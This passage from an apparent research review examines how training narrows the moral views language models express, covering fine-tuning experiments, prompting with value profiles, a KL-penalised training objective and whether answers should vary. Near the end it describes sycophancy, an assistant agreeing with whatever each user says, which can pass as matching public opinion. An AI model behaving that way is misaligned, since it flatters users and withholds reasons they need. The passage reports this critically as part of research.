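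The repair had side effects in some of the twelve runs. In one run, only 35% of answers still leaned toward the side the model had been trained on, and in another, only 21% of free-text answers were valid.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on a second dataset of 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, training Llama towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two measures don't always decline together. The model was already poor at matching answers to these groups before this training. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, while the default stayed at 90%.

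These experiments show that one-sided training can reduce steerability and that the loss is at least partly reversible, but they don't measure how much steerability commercial assistants have lost. Companies train assistants on many goals at once, including following instructions, which would probably protect steerability. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant when the experiment began, and it was highly steerable, like the other models.

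### Naming a view, arguing it and giving it its share

Recovering moral variety could mean that a model can name a view as one that people hold, can argue for it in a way its supporters would accept, or expresses it about as often as people do. The recognition-trained Llama could identify the opposing answers and usually took that side when instructed, but its default still leaned the other way on 90% of questions. It had largely recovered steerable pluralism but not distributional pluralism.

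Russo and colleagues tried to make both a model's verdicts and its reasons match people's, using a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. The method first estimates how often people appeal to each of the 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work. For each new judgment, it draws a small profile from those frequencies, for example three values with weights, and prompts the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. Repeating this produces judgments based on different values.

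With the method, the average difference between the model's and people's verdicts was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best result without it. In the most divisive dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the measure of variety within a dilemma rose from 0.46 to 0.52, closing about half the gap to the human figure. Profiles built from broad moral foundations instead of the 60 specific values did not improve the match.

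The 5-point result is weaker evidence than the overall result, because a fair coin would also be off by only about 5 points if people split between 50/50 and 60/40. Across all the dilemmas, which are spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, a coin would miss by about 25 points on average, and a model that always gave the majority's verdict would do no better. To get within 8 points, the profiled model must have varied its verdicts mostly where people disagreed.

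The gain in values is partly built in, because the prompt names certain values and the classifier then counts the values in the reply. A model could mention loyalty because the prompt named it, without reasoning as a loyal person would. Russo and colleagues don't report asking people who hold a value whether the model argued for it well. They also drew the profiles from the same set of human reasons they used for comparison, so the method still needs a test on a new community. The forum's users may be unusual too, since they like judging strangers' behavior in public.

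Another way to give each view its share is to train on survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant on the percentages of Americans who chose each answer in Pew surveys. Jo compared the model's answers with the survey using Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to match the survey, weighted by how far it would move along the scale of answers. On unseen questions, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing one sampling temperature for the whole survey, without training, reduced it to 0.17, so just over half of the improvement could have come from making the answers less certain. Training on people's answers has an advantage when the model ranks the answers in the wrong order, because raising the temperature can't change that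 order.

Training on the answer percentages doesn't always transfer well. Jo found that the benefit on new topics depended on how closely they related to the training topics. A model trained the same way on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about which patient should receive a kidney. Some of these people had chosen to flip a coin. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's later decisions rose from 45% to 66%. After training, the models began to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

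Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when to be undecided. However, the inputs described only the patients, and people differ in how they respond to the same pair. Suppose everyone chooses the coin in a random fifth of cases, and the model does too. The model's rate of indecision would be exactly right, but 80% of its coin choices would fall in cases where the person made a decision. Researchers would need many people's answers to each pair to judge whether a model chooses the coin as often as people do for that pair.

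Asking a model to state the whole distribution of opinion requires no further training, and it roughly halved the error on Pew questions in Jang and colleagues' tests. However, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's stated distribution can be stable without reliably describing people. Nine open models were asked repeatedly for distributions over travel destinations, restaurants and products. Each gave fairly stable answers, but different models gave very different ones. Llama models of different sizes disagreed with each other more than a single model's answers varied when the prompt changed. These were consumer choices, so the result may not carry over to moral opinions.

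### Setting the shares during training

Dierking and colleagues propose changing the training objective so that a team can choose how often each view appears. They start from the standard RLHF objective and add a charge for missing a target:

(average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p(s) is the share of the model's answers that express view s, q(s) is the target share, and λ sets how strictly training enforces the target. The target could come from a survey or from a decision to give every view an equal share.

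The optimum follows from the standard one. Without the new term, any model π falls short of the best possible score by β · KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence has two parts, one for the difference in the shares of views and one for differences among answers that express the same view. The new term affects only the shares, so the best choice is to keep the answers within each view in the same proportions as in π*, which makes the second part zero. Training then only has to find the shares that minimize

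β · KL(p ‖ p*) + λ · KL(p ‖ q),

where p* contains the shares under π*. The solution is a weighted compromise between the two:

p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = λ/(β + λ).

In the earlier example of an 80/20 split with β at 0.1, the minority's view appeared in about one answer in a million under standard RLHF. With a target of 80/20, it appears 7% of the time when λ is 1 and 18% of the time when λ is 10. A modest λ can therefore stop a view from disappearing, but matching the target closely requires a large one. The method also does not add variety within a view. If standard training would reduce the case for the minority's view to a single stock argument, this method would only make that argument appear more often.

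The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. An AI judge decides whether a prompt raises the chosen value dimension and, if it does, places each of the model's answers on a seven-point scale. Training keeps a running count of the positions and gives extra reward to answers whose position has appeared too rarely. The count pools all relevant prompts because estimating shares for each prompt separately would take too many samples.

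Dierking and colleagues tried this twice, rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. In the first run, the model's probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. The results are promising but preliminary, because the researchers chose the targets themselves instead of taking them from a population, and the same AI judge scored the answers in training and in the final test. They also didn't check whether the models remained steerable.

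### Should moral answers vary?

Any target assumes that moral answers should vary, which some people reject. They think that if one answer is best, a good model should give it every time, particularly if the model acts in the world instead of only describing what people think. They see the KL penalty only as an aid to training, and think that if variety matters for some purpose, engineers should explicitly include it in the reward. On this view, convergence is a fault only when the model converges on a bad answer.

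The opposing view is that a model should give several answers to contested moral questions. People who know the same facts still disagree about these questions because they weigh the same considerations differently. A model that serves as a source of knowledge about human thinking should reflect that range of views. If it gives only one answer, it hides a disagreement that the user may need to know about.

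Much of this dispute depends on what the reward measures. If the reward identifies the best answer, it is hard to deny that a model should always give that answer. But in preference optimization the reward predicts what annotators will choose, so on a contested question the answer with the highest reward is often just the most popular one. Even someone who believes there is a single moral truth has reason to object when training turns a 55% majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's answers, because the majority may be wrong. They might want the model to stay uncertain until there is a better argument, but would not want it to keep refuted views.

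Reasonable disagreement among people doesn't mean that a model's answers should change from run to run. Suppose two hospitals ask the same model about identical pairs of patients and get opposite recommendations, each stated with confidence. The recommendations may match the split in public opinion, but the patients have good reason to complain that chance decided their treatment without anyone knowing. Openly flipping a coin is different, because both patients get the same chance and the hospital admits that the case for each is equally strong. A model that always answered "flip a coin" for such a pair would show no variety, yet it would represent moral uncertainty better than one that picked a patient at random.

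For advice and discussion, consistently setting out the disagreement often seems better than picking a side at random. Most users see only one reply, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, so variety across repeated runs does little to help them. They suggest combining several moral perspectives in a single response. Dierking and colleagues argue instead that a narrow default can be useful as long as the user can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. That works well when people know what they want, but someone asking for moral advice may not know which other views to ask about.

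Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that variety across users can hide sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If an assistant agreed with whatever each resident of a city said about car-free streets, its answers would match public opinion perfectly. It would score well on a measure of the overall shares, even though no resident would hear a reason to reconsider their view.

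Stance-distribution matching has a related weakness because it pools prompts. A model could give only individualist answers to questions about school and only collectivist answers to questions about health, and still meet its target. Users would then see only one side of each question. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled target is still more natural than asking a model to change its stance whenever someone repeats a request.

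Vishwarupe and colleagues want disagreement to be visible within the conversation. They ask that a model say when a view is one of several reasonable ones and point out when the user's view conflicts with others. They also want the model to change its position only for a good reason. It should reconsider if a resident mentions that an ambulance station lies inside the proposed car-free zone, but not if the resident merely repeats the demand more angrily. They accept that what counts as a good reason is open to dispute.

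This is in some tension with steerability, since a model that will argue any side on request may also be quick to agree with whatever the user believes. The two cases differ in what the user asked for. "Write the best case against car-free streets" calls for a one-sided reply, while "I think car-free streets are a mistake, what do you think?" doesn't. Researchers could test whether a model makes this distinction by asking it the same contested question without a user opinion, with a user opinion on either side, and with an explicit request to argue one side. An assistant that handled moral disagreement well would mention the disagreement in every case except the last.
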